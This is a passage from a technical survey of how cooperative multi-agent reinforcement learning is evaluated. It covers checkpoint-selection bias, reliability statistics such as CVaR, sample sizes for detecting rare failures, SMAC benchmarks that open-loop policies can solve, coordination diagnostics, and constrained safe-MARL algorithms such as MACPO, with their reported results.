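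The protocol tests a team 200 times in 2 million steps, so the best score can be lucky. Suppose a team wins 90% of its games throughout training. Its chance of winning all 32 games in a test is 0.9³², or about 3.4%, so around seven of the 200 tests will be perfect. Reporting the best score would then give a 100% win rate for a team that loses one game in ten. Agarwal and colleagues warn that maximum scores during training are biased upwards in this way. *RLDISCOVER* measured the effect by retesting programs selected as the best of many candidates, and on seven of nine tasks the selected program did slightly worse.

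The protocol's 320 extra episodes largely remove this bias from the reported score. They should be new episodes, since reusing the 32 used to pick the best checkpoint would bring back some of the bias. An imbalance between types of algorithm remains, because MAPPO trains for ten times as many steps as QMIX and so, at the same testing interval, has 2,000 checkpoints to choose from instead of 200.

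The absolute score does not reveal a collapse later in training, even though it is measured on new episodes. If a team reaches 0.9 halfway through training and then falls to 0.2, its absolute score is still 0.9. On a simulated running robot, Colas and colleagues found that the best policies of four algorithms beat their final ones by between 7% and 11%. For a fifth algorithm, which stores good policies and so cannot lose them, the difference was under 2%. The five algorithms ranked the same on both measures, so the choice of measure did not matter much there.

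In cooperative MARL, summary scores can hide differences that appear in the learning curves. Wijesundara and colleagues report that on JaxNav, a multi-robot navigation environment, the returns of MAPPO and MASPO levelled off or declined late in training while those of MARS stayed high. Their summary table, which uses absolute returns, gives the three algorithms interquartile means of 0.88, 0.89 and 0.89. A reader who saw only the table would conclude that they perform equally well, but the protocol also requires learning curves, which show the difference.

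Whether a late collapse is a safety problem depends on how an operator uses the algorithm. If the operator trains in a simulator, saves the best team and never changes it, the collapse only wastes computing time. If the team keeps learning while it controls a real grid, the collapse happens on the grid. An operator who cannot test every checkpoint thoroughly may also save one from after the collapse. In these two cases the final score is more relevant than the best one, and a paper can easily report both. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the loss of performance during training as a separate quantity and reports it over 30 random seeds for each method and environment.

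### Measuring reliability directly

The statistics above summarise how well an algorithm performs. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) introduces a separate set for its consistency. These metrics cover variation over time within a training run, across training runs, and across episodes of one trained policy. For each kind of variation, they measure dispersion (the width of the distribution) and risk (how bad its worst outcomes are).

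Their measure of dispersion is the interquartile range, IQR(X) = Q₇₅(X) − Q₂₅(X), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Their measure of risk is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which originated in finance:

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

VaR_α(X) is the value that separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest, so CVaR is the average of those worst outcomes (the worst 5% when α = 0.05). In the table, Rₜ is the policy's score on the t-th test during training.

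| Source of variation | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time, within one training run | IQR of the changes Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁ in a sliding window | CVaR of the changes Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁, and CVaR of the drawdown, which is Rₜ minus the highest score so far |
| Training runs | IQR of the runs' scores at the same stage of training, after smoothing | CVaR of the runs' final scores |
| Episodes of one trained policy | IQR of the episode returns | CVaR of the episode returns |

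Measuring changes from one test to the next keeps steady improvement from counting as instability. The drawdown shows a collapse, even one made up of many small losses. A team that climbs to 0.9 and then sinks to 0.2 ends with a drawdown of −0.7, although the drawdown doesn't affect its absolute score. Drawdowns can be compared only if the researchers tested both algorithms equally often.

A comparison needs a measure of the worst runs as well as a measure of dispersion. In the earlier example, algorithm A scored 0.9 eight times and 0 twice. Its 25th and 75th percentiles are both 0.9, so its interquartile range is 0, the same as if it had scored 0.9 every time. Its CVaR for the worst fifth of runs is 0, against 0.8 for algorithm B. Chan and colleagues note that the interquartile range cuts off the tails and propose CVaR to complement it. They also note that training scores often form two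 clusters, one near the starting level and one near the best level, so a split like algorithm A's is plausible.

CVaR can also hide rare failures, almost as much as the mean does when α is large. Suppose a team earns 100 in 99 episodes out of 100 and 0 in the other. Its mean return is 99, and its CVaR is 80 for the worst 5% of episodes but 0 for the worst 1%. Readers can therefore learn very little from a CVaR reported without its α.

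Chan and colleagues applied the measures to two sets of single-agent algorithms. On simulated robots, they trained five algorithms 30 times on each task. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance and were about equal, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. After training, both did relatively poorly on the reliability measures across episodes. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had a significantly better median score than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. An algorithm's performance rank was therefore a poor guide to its reliability rank, as was its reliability during training to its reliability afterwards.

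These results show that an algorithm can do well on one of these properties and poorly on another, but not how often this happens in teams of agents. On the robot tasks, the settings were tuned for the best final performance, and tuning for consistency might have ranked the algorithms differently. The Atari data had only five runs per game, so any estimate of the worst runs rests on one or two of them. To combine tasks, Chan and colleagues rank the algorithms on each task and average the ranks. This avoids the rescaling problem, but an algorithm in second place gets the same rank whether its worst runs were slightly worse than the winner's or catastrophic. They also recommend looking at each environment separately, which is more useful for a safety decision.

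*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) builds on these measures to test how the choice of reward function affects the reliability of agents that defend computer networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises researchers to report CVaR and worst-case figures for any safety-critical task, and to compute them for delays or safety costs as well as returns. For a cost, higher values are worse, so CVaR averages the upper tail, E[L | L ≥ q_ρ(L)], where L is the cost and q_ρ is its ρ-quantile, for example the 95th percentile.

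### What a clean test proves

A test in which a team never fails looks reassuring, but how much it proves depends on its length. If a team fails in a fraction p of episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance that it completes n episodes without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

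A team with a higher failure rate than this would complete the test without failing less than one time in twenty.

| Episodes without a failure | Failure rates that the test rules out |
|---|---|
| 32 | above 8.9% |
| 320 | above 0.93% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% |
| 30,000 | above 0.01% |

The protocol's routine test of 32 episodes therefore cannot distinguish a perfect team from one that fails 5% of the time. A team that fails in 1% of episodes would have a 72% chance of completing the test with no failures. The longer test of 320 episodes would usually catch that team, but a team that fails once in a thousand episodes would still have a 73% chance of showing no failures.

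For a power grid, even one failure in a thousand episodes may be too many. To show that a team of agents fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, researchers would need to run about 30,000 episodes without a failure. If each episode lasts four weeks, or 8,064 five-minute steps, the test would take about 242 million steps, twelve times as many as the protocol allows for training MAPPO. A single failure would make the required test longer.

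Comparing two rare failure rates also takes many episodes. Suppose one team fails in 1% of episodes and another in 0.5%. In 320 episodes, the first will have about three failures and the second one or two, and chance could easily reverse that order. An 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would require roughly 4,700 episodes from each team. The protocol's tests therefore include too few episodes to show that an algorithm has halved a failure rate of this size.

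The arithmetic assumes that the test episodes are independent and resemble the conditions the team will face. If a simulator draws on only 50 recorded weeks of electricity demand, 30,000 episodes will repeat each week 600 times on average. The results could be very precise for those 50 weeks but show little about how the team would handle an unusual winter.

### Why one training run says little about the next

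The independence assumption fails more fundamentally if all the episodes come from one training run, because they measure only one team of agents and another run would produce a different team.

The distinction shows in the variance of an average score. If a group trains an algorithm R times and tests each team on E episodes, the variance is approximately

σ²(runs)/R + σ²(episodes)/(R × E)

where σ²(runs) is the variance between teams from different training runs, and σ²(episodes) is the variance between episodes of one team. More test episodes shrink only the second term. With one training run and a million test episodes, the first term is as large as ever, and the group has no way to estimate it.

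Suppose, as in the earlier grid example, that one training run in ten produces a useless team. A group that trains once will probably get a good team, and 30,000 episodes without a failure will correctly show that it is good. But the next training run still has a 10% chance of producing a useless one. The episodes are therefore enough evidence for an operator who buys the trained team, but an operator who buys the algorithm and retrains it for a different grid, or after new lines open, needs evidence from many training runs.

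The same formula gives the number of runs needed. If all ten runs in the protocol succeed, the result rules out only failure rates above about 26%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports success on all 50 random seeds and, using a slightly more cautious formula, calculates that the chance of success for a new seed could still be as low as 92.9%. Ruling out failure rates above 1% would take about 300 runs, all successful. The older actor-critic method needed nine hours of training on the warehouse tasks, so 300 runs would take almost four months on one machine.

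A bootstrap interval does not solve this problem, because it can only resample runs that happened. If ten runs all score 0.8, every resample also scores 0.8 and the interval has no width. If each run has a 20% chance of failing, no failure will appear in ten runs about one time in nine, or in three runs about half the time. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe single-agent learning, found this when it increased its training runs from three to 20. On two of its eight tasks, the confidence interval widened because the first three runs had happened to agree and the next 17 did not.

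The number of runs needed varies by task. In *CRAX*, ten runs reduced the margin of error to about 5% of the mean score on two tasks but left it at around 30% on three others. Colas and colleagues checked their choice of 20 runs by training one algorithm 40 times and comparing random groups of 20. Their tests found a false difference in no more than about 5% of the comparisons, which is the intended rate. Ten runs may be enough to compare average performance on a task where scores vary little between runs, but the protocol's fixed number will be too low for some others.

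Repeating a run with the same random seed does not remove the variation either. Karbasi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning*, examine what it would take to guarantee the same result twice. They call an algorithm ρ-replicable if two executions that share their internal random numbers, but collect separate samples from the environment, produce exactly the same policy with probability at least 1 − ρ:

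P[𝒜(S; r) = 𝒜(S′; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ

Here S and S′ are the two sets of samples and r is the shared random string. Such algorithms exist for small problems in which a program can list every state and action and sample the result of any action on request. Without the guarantee, the amount of data needed for a near-optimal policy grows roughly in proportion to N, the number of state-action pairs, but the paper's main algorithm needs roughly N³ to provide it. Another method in the paper reduces this to N², but its computing time grows exponentially. A power grid has far too many states for either method, and commonly used neural-network methods offer no comparable guarantee, so each new training run is in effect a new random draw from the policies they can produce.

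This variation comes from hyperparameters as well as random seeds. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning* compares variation between seeds with variation between sets of hyperparameters, and recommends a way of dividing computing time between the two that reduces uncertainty more than extra seeds alone. A group that tunes once and then trains from ten seeds learns how much results vary at those settings, but an operator who has to retune the algorithm for a new grid faces both kinds of variation.

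## Do the popular environments test coordination?

The popular environments often do not test coordination. Better statistics make a comparison more precise, but the comparison is useful only if the tasks require the skill being evaluated. On many maps in SMAC, one of the two most widely used environments in this literature, a team can win without observing the battle. In a wider set of 37 tasks, memory reliably helped agents in fewer than half.

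### Winning StarCraft battles by the clock

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), which introduced SMAC, describes its scenarios as requiring rich cooperative behaviour under partial observability. In *SMACv2* (2022), Ellis, Cook and colleagues tested this by training MAPPO and QMIX agents that received only an identity number and the current time step. Such policies are called open-loop because they cannot react to what friends or enemies do. The learning algorithm could still use the full state during training, as it normally does.

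On several maps, including 2s3z and bane_vs_bane, the open-loop version of MAPPO did as well as the normal version. On others, such as 27m_vs_30m, it did clearly worse but still won many games. MAPPO's open-loop version learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, but QMIX's did well there. The only maps where neither algorithm could learn a good open-loop policy were 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m. The choice of maps therefore affects what kind of skill a study measures, as well as which algorithm wins.

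A timer can work because the battles hardly vary. If the starting state is always the same and each joint action always has the same result, some fixed sequence of actions is optimal, and the agents never need to check what has happened. In SMAC, the unit types and starting positions on each map are constant. The enemy units also follow a single command in the map file, which tells them to advance towards a certain point and attack. *SMAClite* (2023), which introduces a lightweight version of SMAC, changed the difficulty of StarCraft's built-in AI on three maps and found that the enemy units behaved exactly the same. It then removed the AI player and concluded that the AI player had never given the units any orders.

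Ellis and colleagues also measured how well the time step alone could predict the estimate of the team's future return that QMIX had learned from normal training. On all but one of the maps they tested, the typical error was below 12% of the average estimate. The observations added little because the time step already indicated how the battle was going.

### What SMACv2 changed

SMACv2 changes SMAC's maps in three ways. Before each episode, the simulator draws each unit's type at random from three possibilities. It also randomises the starting positions, either placing the two teams as mirror images or surrounding the agents with enemies. Each unit type also has its own sight and attack ranges, close to those in the real game, whereas SMAC used the same ranges for all types.

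The open-loop policy failed on every SMACv2 map, including those where QMIX and MAPPO won often. Ellis and colleagues trained each algorithm only three times, too few to rank them reliably, but chance is unlikely to explain a failure on every map.

Randomness forces agents to look at their surroundings, but it does not force them to rely on each other's information. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder variant, the extended partial observability challenge. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it normally, but in the recommended setting its teammates cannot see that enemy for the rest of the episode, even at close range. The variant also removes the list of currently valid attacks, which would otherwise reveal the enemy's presence. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of these tasks when every agent could see every enemy in range, but did poorly in the recommended setting.

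### Five measurements of how a team coordinates

Hiding observations shows whether a task needs any observation, but not whether it needs memory or teamwork. In 2026, Tessera and colleagues published a set of diagnostic tests for both. Most of the tests use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Conditional mutual information does the same after taking a third thing into account:

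MI(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, not the horizon. If an agent opens a switch half the time and we know nothing else, its action has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information is also one bit if we can predict the action exactly from Y, and zero if Y doesn't help us predict it.

For agents i and j at time t, let o be an agent's current observation, a its current action, h its history up to the previous step, and m the internal state of a network with memory. The five main measurements are:

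- The memory gap is J(with memory) − J(without memory), where J is the average test return. Tessera and colleagues pair training runs that share a seed and test whether the differences tend to be positive.
- History-action relevance is MI(mᵢ; aᵢ | oᵢ). It shows how far an agent's memory helps to predict its action once its current observation is known.
- Private information flow is MI(hᵢ, oᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ, oⱼ). It shows whether what agent i has seen and done helps to predict agent j's action, beyond what agent j has seen and done itself.
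- Synchronous coupling is MI(aᵢ; aⱼ | oᵢ, oⱼ). It shows whether two agents' simultaneous actions are related in a way that their current observations don't explain.
- Directed information is (1/T) Σₜ MI(hᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ), averaged over the T steps of an episode. It shows whether agent i's past helps to predict what agent j does next.

Suppose two power-grid agents share a border line that either can relieve. If they alternate, one on odd steps and the other on even steps, their actions are synchronously coupled. If one agent reroutes power and the other responds to the changed load a few steps later, the directed information is positive. But if agent 1 always relieves the line and agent 2 never does, synchronous coupling is zero because each action is already certain, so the measure fails to detect completely fixed conventions like this one.

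Estimates of mutual information from limited data can be above zero even when two variables are unrelated. To allow for this, Tessera and colleagues repeat the calculation after shuffling each agent's actions within each episode. This preserves how often the agent takes each action but destroys the order and any link to its teammates. They count a property as present only if the real data give a higher value than the average for the shuffled data. They count memory as useful only if history-action relevance passes this comparison and the memory gap is statistically significant.

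The comparison is an easy test to pass, so a failure is more informative than a pass. A scenario passes if any agent's value exceeds the average under any of four training set-ups (IPPO or MAPPO, each with or without memory), and random variation alone can push a value above the average.

Private information flow is particularly hard to interpret. In a Dec-POMDP, agent j can act only on its own history, so if that history were fully known, nothing agent i had seen could improve a prediction of j's action, and the measure would be zero. Tessera and colleagues have to approximate the history with a network's internal state or a short window of recent steps. A positive value therefore shows that agent i's information is related to j's action in a way this approximation misses, but it does not prove that j needed something only agent i knew.

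### What 37 scenarios required

Tessera and colleagues trained each set-up ten times on scenarios from seven groups of tasks. SMAX is a fast reimplementation of SMAC, and MaBrax is a fast version of Multi-Agent MuJoCo. The table gives the number of scenarios that passed each test.

| Group (number of scenarios) | Memory raised returns | Teammate's information predicted actions | Synchronous coordination | Temporal coordination |
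|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps (9) | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps (3) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax (5) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, version 1 (5) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked, version 2 (11) | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All (37) | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

History-action relevance passed the shuffled-data comparison in all 37 scenarios, which indicates that agents' actions were related to their past, but memory measurably improved returns in only 16. In ten scenarios, agents influenced each other over time without any detectable synchronous coupling.

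MPE was the only group in which every scenario passed every test. Its three tasks show how the flow of information affects teamwork. Directed information was highest in the task where a stationary speaker sees the goal and must guide a listener through a narrow message channel. Agents' actions depended most on memory and on each other's private information in the task where they must spread out over several landmarks without communicating. Agents made little use of memory in the third task, where a rich communication channel repeats the goal at every step.

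Memory helped on all nine of the original maps in SMAX, but this does not necessarily contradict the results of Ellis and colleagues. A network with memory can count time steps, so an agent could use its memory to follow a timed routine. Better performance with memory is therefore not enough to show that the agent is working out what it cannot see.

The two versions of Overcooked provide a check on the tests, because the second deliberately changed what players can observe. In version 1, both players see the whole kitchen. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) restricts each player's view, hides recipe information from some players and adds randomness. One of five layouts in version 1 passed the test for private information flow, compared with nine of 11 in version 2. The number passing the test for temporal coordination rose from two of five to all 11. The tests thus detected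 the intended change. But memory did not help in any layout of either version, so hiding information from players does not guarantee that they will benefit from memory.

SMACv2 shows no such contrast. Two-thirds of the original maps passed the test for private information flow, as did two-thirds of the SMACv2-style maps. One likely reason is that Ellis and colleagues put most of the hidden information into their extended challenge, which was not tested.

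### Conventions that ignore observations

An earlier paper by the same team, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025), shows how agents can coordinate almost perfectly without observing anything. In its "prediction game", four agents each choose an action at every step and predict what the others will choose. They share a reward that increases with the accuracy of their predictions. Each agent sees the previous actions of its two neighbours, but the researchers also trained "blind" agents that received no observations, not even the time step.

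| Average score | Memory | No memory | Blind, with memory network | Blind, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents trained together | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two agents replaced by fixed-policy agents | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

The blind agents scored nearly as well as the others because the easiest way to make a teammate predictable is to agree on a pattern and stick to it. The agents that could see learned much the same strategy, and their actions depended only weakly on their observations or memory. When the researchers replaced two agents with simple programs that cycled through the actions, scores roughly halved. The cycles were easy to observe, but agents that could see their neighbours did no better than blind ones because they had never learned to use that information.

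The researchers then trained new agents alongside the cycling programs from the start. Each episode began at a random point in the cycle, so agents could not agree on a pattern in advance. Agents with memory learned to identify and predict the cycles, those without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The learning algorithm was the same as before, so it can train agents to use their observations when the task requires it. This supports the paper's main argument that a convention which ignores observations is evidence of a flaw in the benchmark.

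The prediction game is artificial and lends itself to a convention. However, the same paper found a similar weakness in MaBrax, where several agents control one robot's joints. Blind agents earned non-trivial returns on some of the robots, so a good return on these tasks is weak evidence that the agents are responding to one another.

### Learned behaviour is not the same as a task's requirements

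These diagnostics all describe what particular algorithms learned. Tessera and colleagues tested only IPPO and MAPPO. A stronger algorithm might use memory where these did not, or find a shortcut in a task that passed the diagnostics.

In Hanabi, players must work out their own cards from their partners' hints, and few games seem to depend more on private information. Yet Hanabi failed every test except the one for temporal coordination. It unsurprisingly failed the test for synchronous coordination, since players take turns. Memory also gave agents no advantage. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to IPPO and MAPPO failing to exploit their memory networks, though it could also mean that the game does not need memory. The 2025 paper also found no advantage and points to another possible cause. Its agents could see the entire discard pile at every step, so they had part of the game's history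 without needing to remember it.

On MaBrax's four-legged "ant" robot, agents with memory earned about 1,000 points less than agents without it. An agent can always ignore its memory, so the loss must come from the difficulty of training. The memory gap therefore reflects both how useful memory is and how hard it is to learn to use.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by counting specific events. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) built a simulator in which agents choose tasks at different locations. If several agents choose the same task, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose a turn. The simulator records these conflicts, the lost turns and the number of different tasks agents take on at once. Teams with nearly identical returns differed substantially on these counts, and a penalty for conflicts changed how agents coordinated while barely affecting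 the return. The counts require no statistical model, but interpreting them requires context, because a team that does very little will also have few conflicts. In a power grid, the equivalent would be to count how often two agents respond to the same overload, or how often neither does.

### Fixed or generated tasks?

The main remedy for memorised routines is to generate a new task for each episode, which makes it much harder to succeed with one sequence of actions. But when episodes vary in difficulty, a research group needs more of them to measure average performance with the same precision. Results are also comparable only if every group draws its tasks from the same distribution, and SMACv2 makes it easy to define new distributions.

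Results on fixed tasks are easier to compare, since every algorithm is tested on the same map. Fixed tasks are also easier to overfit, both by one algorithm and by a field that spends years adjusting its methods to the same few maps. A long test on a fixed task can be less informative than it looks, because 320 episodes with the same map, enemy and starting positions may be close to one test repeated 320 times.

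Generated tasks can also contain regularities. SMACv2 uses the same probabilities for training and testing, so a good score shows that a team can handle new combinations of familiar units, but not that it can handle unfamiliar kinds of battle. *MARPO* (2025) uses a variant called SMAC-Hard, which mixes several opponent scripts and switches between them at random. This makes the opponent's behavior less predictable, which random starting positions do not.

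*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) argues that even random maps are not enough if they always demand the same kind of teamwork. Its environment, ALEM, is a survival game in which agents mine, build and fight. Each episode randomly sets which objects need several agents, how many they need, and whether the agents must act at the same time or one after another. The researchers ran the diagnostic tests on trained teams as they added these features. Private information flow rose from 0.31 in a basic multi-agent version to 0.61 in the full game, and synchronous coupling rose from 0.017 to 0.061. These results suggest that the new features changed how agents behaved, but they come from a single environment, and its developers include the lead researcher behind the tests.

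*MARL-BattleGrounds* takes a middle course, with 52 hand-designed maps split into 42 for training, five for choosing between versions of an algorithm and five for the final test. Every group tests on the same five maps and trains on none of them. Five maps are a small sample, and a public test set will gradually become less useful as researchers learn which methods do well on it. Developers could use the same approach for a generated environment by publishing a fixed list of test seeds and replacing it from time to time. Ellis and colleagues recommend using several benchmarks where possible, because a flaw in one environment's design affects all of its maps.

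### When conditions change

A high score earned through a fixed routine is weak evidence of how a team will behave once conditions change. Suppose a grid simulator replays the same week in every episode, and one line always overloads at step 500. A team can earn a high return with no safety violations by rerouting power at step 499 every time. If demand peaks an hour earlier in real use, the overload will begin 11 steps before the team responds. Under the rules of the grid benchmark described earlier, the line would disconnect after three steps. The operator could not have predicted this failure from the team's average return or its record of violations.

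A test with noisy sensors might not reveal the problem either. Tessera and colleagues point out that a team ignoring its observations may tolerate sensor noise well but fail when the environment or its partners change. They added noise to two MPE tasks and found that performance fell further in the task where agents' actions depended more on their observations. Two tasks are not much evidence, but the reasoning is sound, because sensor noise cannot mislead an agent that ignores its observations. A benchmark that measured robustness only by adding noise could therefore rank a team that follows a timed routine above one that monitors the grid.

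An easy safeguard is to train the same algorithm with its observations hidden, once with the time step as input and once without, and to report both scores as additional baselines. If a blind team keeps the lines within their limits almost as often as a team that can see, the benchmark gives no evidence that either would detect an unexpected overload.

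## How is safety measured when it is written as a constraint?

Most research on safe MARL counts unsafe events in a cost signal, separate from reward, and considers a team safe if its average cost per episode stays under a limit. Keeping the cost separate prevents high reward from offsetting unsafe events, which can happen when they are penalized within the reward. But a low average can still hide rare, severe failures, and a team can meet the limit while achieving almost nothing. On one power-grid benchmark, teams trained under a cost limit kept the grid running for about as long as it ran with no control, or for much less time.

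### The constrained Markov game

The standard model is the constrained Markov game. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, used it to design two algorithms that later papers treat as baselines. It has the same agents, states, actions, transitions and shared reward as the Dec-POMDP, although in this version every agent observes the full state. It adds two things:

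- Cᵢⱼ is a cost function. Cᵢⱼ(s, aᵢ) is the cost of type j that agent i incurs by taking action aᵢ in state s. One agent can have several types, such as line overloads and disconnected customers.
- dᵢⱼ is the cost limit, the most of that cost that agent i may accumulate.

The aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected return among those that meet every limit:

E[Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢⱼ(sₜ, aᵢ,ₜ)] ≤ dᵢⱼ for every agent i and cost type j

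The E means that the limit applies to an average over episodes, so a single episode can go far above it. The exception is a limit of zero, because costs in this work are never negative and their average is zero only if practically every episode has no violation.

The discount factor γ also matters. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for less than 1% of one at the start. A team that is unsafe at every step of a 1,000-step episode has a total cost of 1,000 without discounting but only about 100 with it, so a limit of 25 is far stricter without discounting. Papers can mix discounted limits with undiscounted results. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the limit with discounting, but some of its reported costs are above 900, so these must be undiscounted totals.

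### Whose cost is it?

Gu and colleagues give each agent its own costs, which depend directly on only that agent's action. Other agents can still affect those costs later by changing the state. In their example, a car that runs a red light might not endanger other cars immediately, but the traffic it causes can soon lead to accidents.

The alternative is one cost for the whole team, C(s, **a**). Marchesini and colleagues chose this for their power-grid benchmark after discussions with grid operators, because a change in one area can overload a line in another. With separate costs, the agent that owned the overloaded line would incur a cost caused by its neighbour's action. Separate costs can also inflate the total, because if three agents each record the same collision, adding up their costs counts it three times.

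A shared cost does not show which agent caused the violation, which can make learning harder. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes three robots pushing a large package past an obstacle. One robot should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. If all three receive the same penalty when the package hits the obstacle, they all learn to hold back and the package stops.

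The SafeDiSTL algorithm divides each increase in the shared cost according to how strongly each agent's action influenced the violation. It calculates this influence by differentiating through the simulator's equations of motion. If the cost rises by 3 and three robots' shares of the influence are 60%, 30% and 10%, the algorithm multiplies the increase by each robot's share and by the number of robots. The resulting costs of 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9 average 3, so the team's cost stays the same. The calculation uses the size of the influence but not its direction, so a robot that pushed hard to avoid an obstacle can receive a large share of the cost.

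### How MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO enforce a limit

MAPPO-Lagrangian, the simpler of Gu and colleagues' two algorithms, puts a price on cost. For a single cost with limit d, it trains the team to maximise

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected cost and λ is the price, called a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm also keeps adjusting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

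Here η is a step size. If the limit is 25, the team's cost is 45 and η is 0.01, λ rises by 0.2. λ keeps rising until the cost falls below the limit, and then λ falls. The cost can therefore swing above and below the limit during training. Ji and colleagues saw this with single-agent algorithms, where the Lagrangian method spent more of its training far above or far below the limit than a MACPO-type method did.

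Multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO) applies the cost limit at every update. The agents update their policies one at a time in random order, and each accounts for the changes earlier agents have made. An agent looks for a policy close to its old one that raises the predicted return and keeps its predicted cost under the limit. If no such policy exists, it takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing cost.

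Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised form of this procedure never lowers the return and meets every limit at every update. The proof rests on a bound on how far an agent's cost can rise:

new cost ≤ old cost + predicted change + ν Σₕ D(πₕ, πₕ′), where ν = 4γ max|A| / (1 − γ)²

D measures how much agent h's new policy πₕ′ differs from its old policy πₕ in the state where they differ most. Max|A| is the most that one action can change the expected future cost.

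The bound is too loose to be useful in practice. With γ = 0.99, ν is 39,600 times max|A|. In Ji and colleagues' code, the target for each MACPO update is an average D of at most 0.01. Even if D never exceeded 0.01 in any state, the last term would be 396 times max|A| for each agent, which would far exceed a limit of 25 in most tasks. The practical algorithm therefore drops this term, estimates the average difference between policies from samples, and replaces the cost function with a linear approximation. The theorem also assumes that the team's first joint policy is safe, but the experiments began with unsafe policies. The guarantee supports the design of MACPO, but it does not show that any particular trained team is safe.

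### The test suites

Gu and colleagues also built two sets of tasks, because no public benchmark for safe MARL existed. Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo adds unsafe areas that the shared robot must avoid as it moves forward. Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite does the same with robot arms, in tasks such as two arms fitting a peg into a hole. Over five training runs per algorithm, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian reduced costs to zero or nearly zero, while MAPPO, IPPO and the related method HAPPO mostly failed to stay within the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, but neither earned more than HAPPO on any task.

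Other suites, including Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym and the robot-hand tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, use Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many copies of a task in parallel on a graphics processor. In the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, one hand throws a ball and the other catches it and puts it in a target location. A joint in the forefinger can bend 20 degrees either way, but each step it spends beyond 10 degrees adds one to the cost.

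Safety-Gymnasium also has eight multi-agent "velocity" tasks, in which several agents again share one robot's body. The team earns more reward by moving faster, but each step above a speed limit adds one to the cost. Because speed is a property of the whole body, individual costs work much like a shared one. A low cost here is weak evidence that the agents are responding to one another, as is a good return on the similar robots in MaBrax.

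### Reward beside cost

The table shows Ji and colleagues' results for the velocity tasks, with the reward followed by the cost. The cost limit is 25. "Ant (2 × 4)" means two agents with four joints each.

| Task | MAPPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (2 × 4) | 4,260 / 894 | 2,423 / 0 | 2,169 / 3.4 |
| Ant (4 × 2) | 4,309 / 950 | 2,171 / 0 | 2,172 / 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah (2 × 3) | 5,058 / 976 | 1,751 / 0.3 | 2,470 / 32.1 |
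| HalfCheetah (6 × 1) | 5,062 / 981 | 1,439 / 0.6 | 1,831 / 9.3 |
| Hopper (3 × 1) | 2,115 / 565 | 1,002 / 0 | 461 / 25.8 |
| Humanoid (9 + 8) | 975 / 159 | 527 / 21.0 | 512 / 32.5 |
| Swimmer (2 × 1) | 39.9 / 101.9 | 27.9 / 59.7 | −4.0 / 20.8 |
| Walker2d (2 × 3) | 2,691 / 575 | 1,619 / 0.3 | 714 / 30.2 |

On the first Ant task, MAPPO-Lagrangian eliminates the cost and earns 43% less reward than MAPPO. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because MAPPO earns its reward partly by speeding. Nobody knows the highest reward a team could earn within the limit, so the table cannot show how much of the loss was avoidable. The six-agent HalfCheetah task suggests that MAPPO-Lagrangian restricts the agents more than necessary, because MACPO also met the limit there and earned 27% more than MAPPO-Lagrangian.

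MAPPO-Lagrangian failed only on Swimmer, where its cost was more than twice the limit. MACPO met the limit there, but its negative reward suggests that the robot made little or no forward progress. Ji and colleagues leave Swimmer out of the summary table in the main text and report it only in the full results in the appendix.

MACPO exceeded the limit on four of the eight tasks, even though it is the algorithm with the hard constraint. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms kept their average costs within the limit on velocity tasks, but their own figures contradict this. Unfamiliarity with MACPO probably doesn't explain this, since Yaodong Yang worked on both the algorithm and this benchmark.

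These results come from ten evaluations over several random seeds, and the paper's table has no measure of spread. MACPO's cost of 25.8 on Hopper may not differ meaningfully from the limit of 25. An average cost of zero is also weak evidence of safety, because ten episodes without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of 25%.

### Why an average cost can mislead

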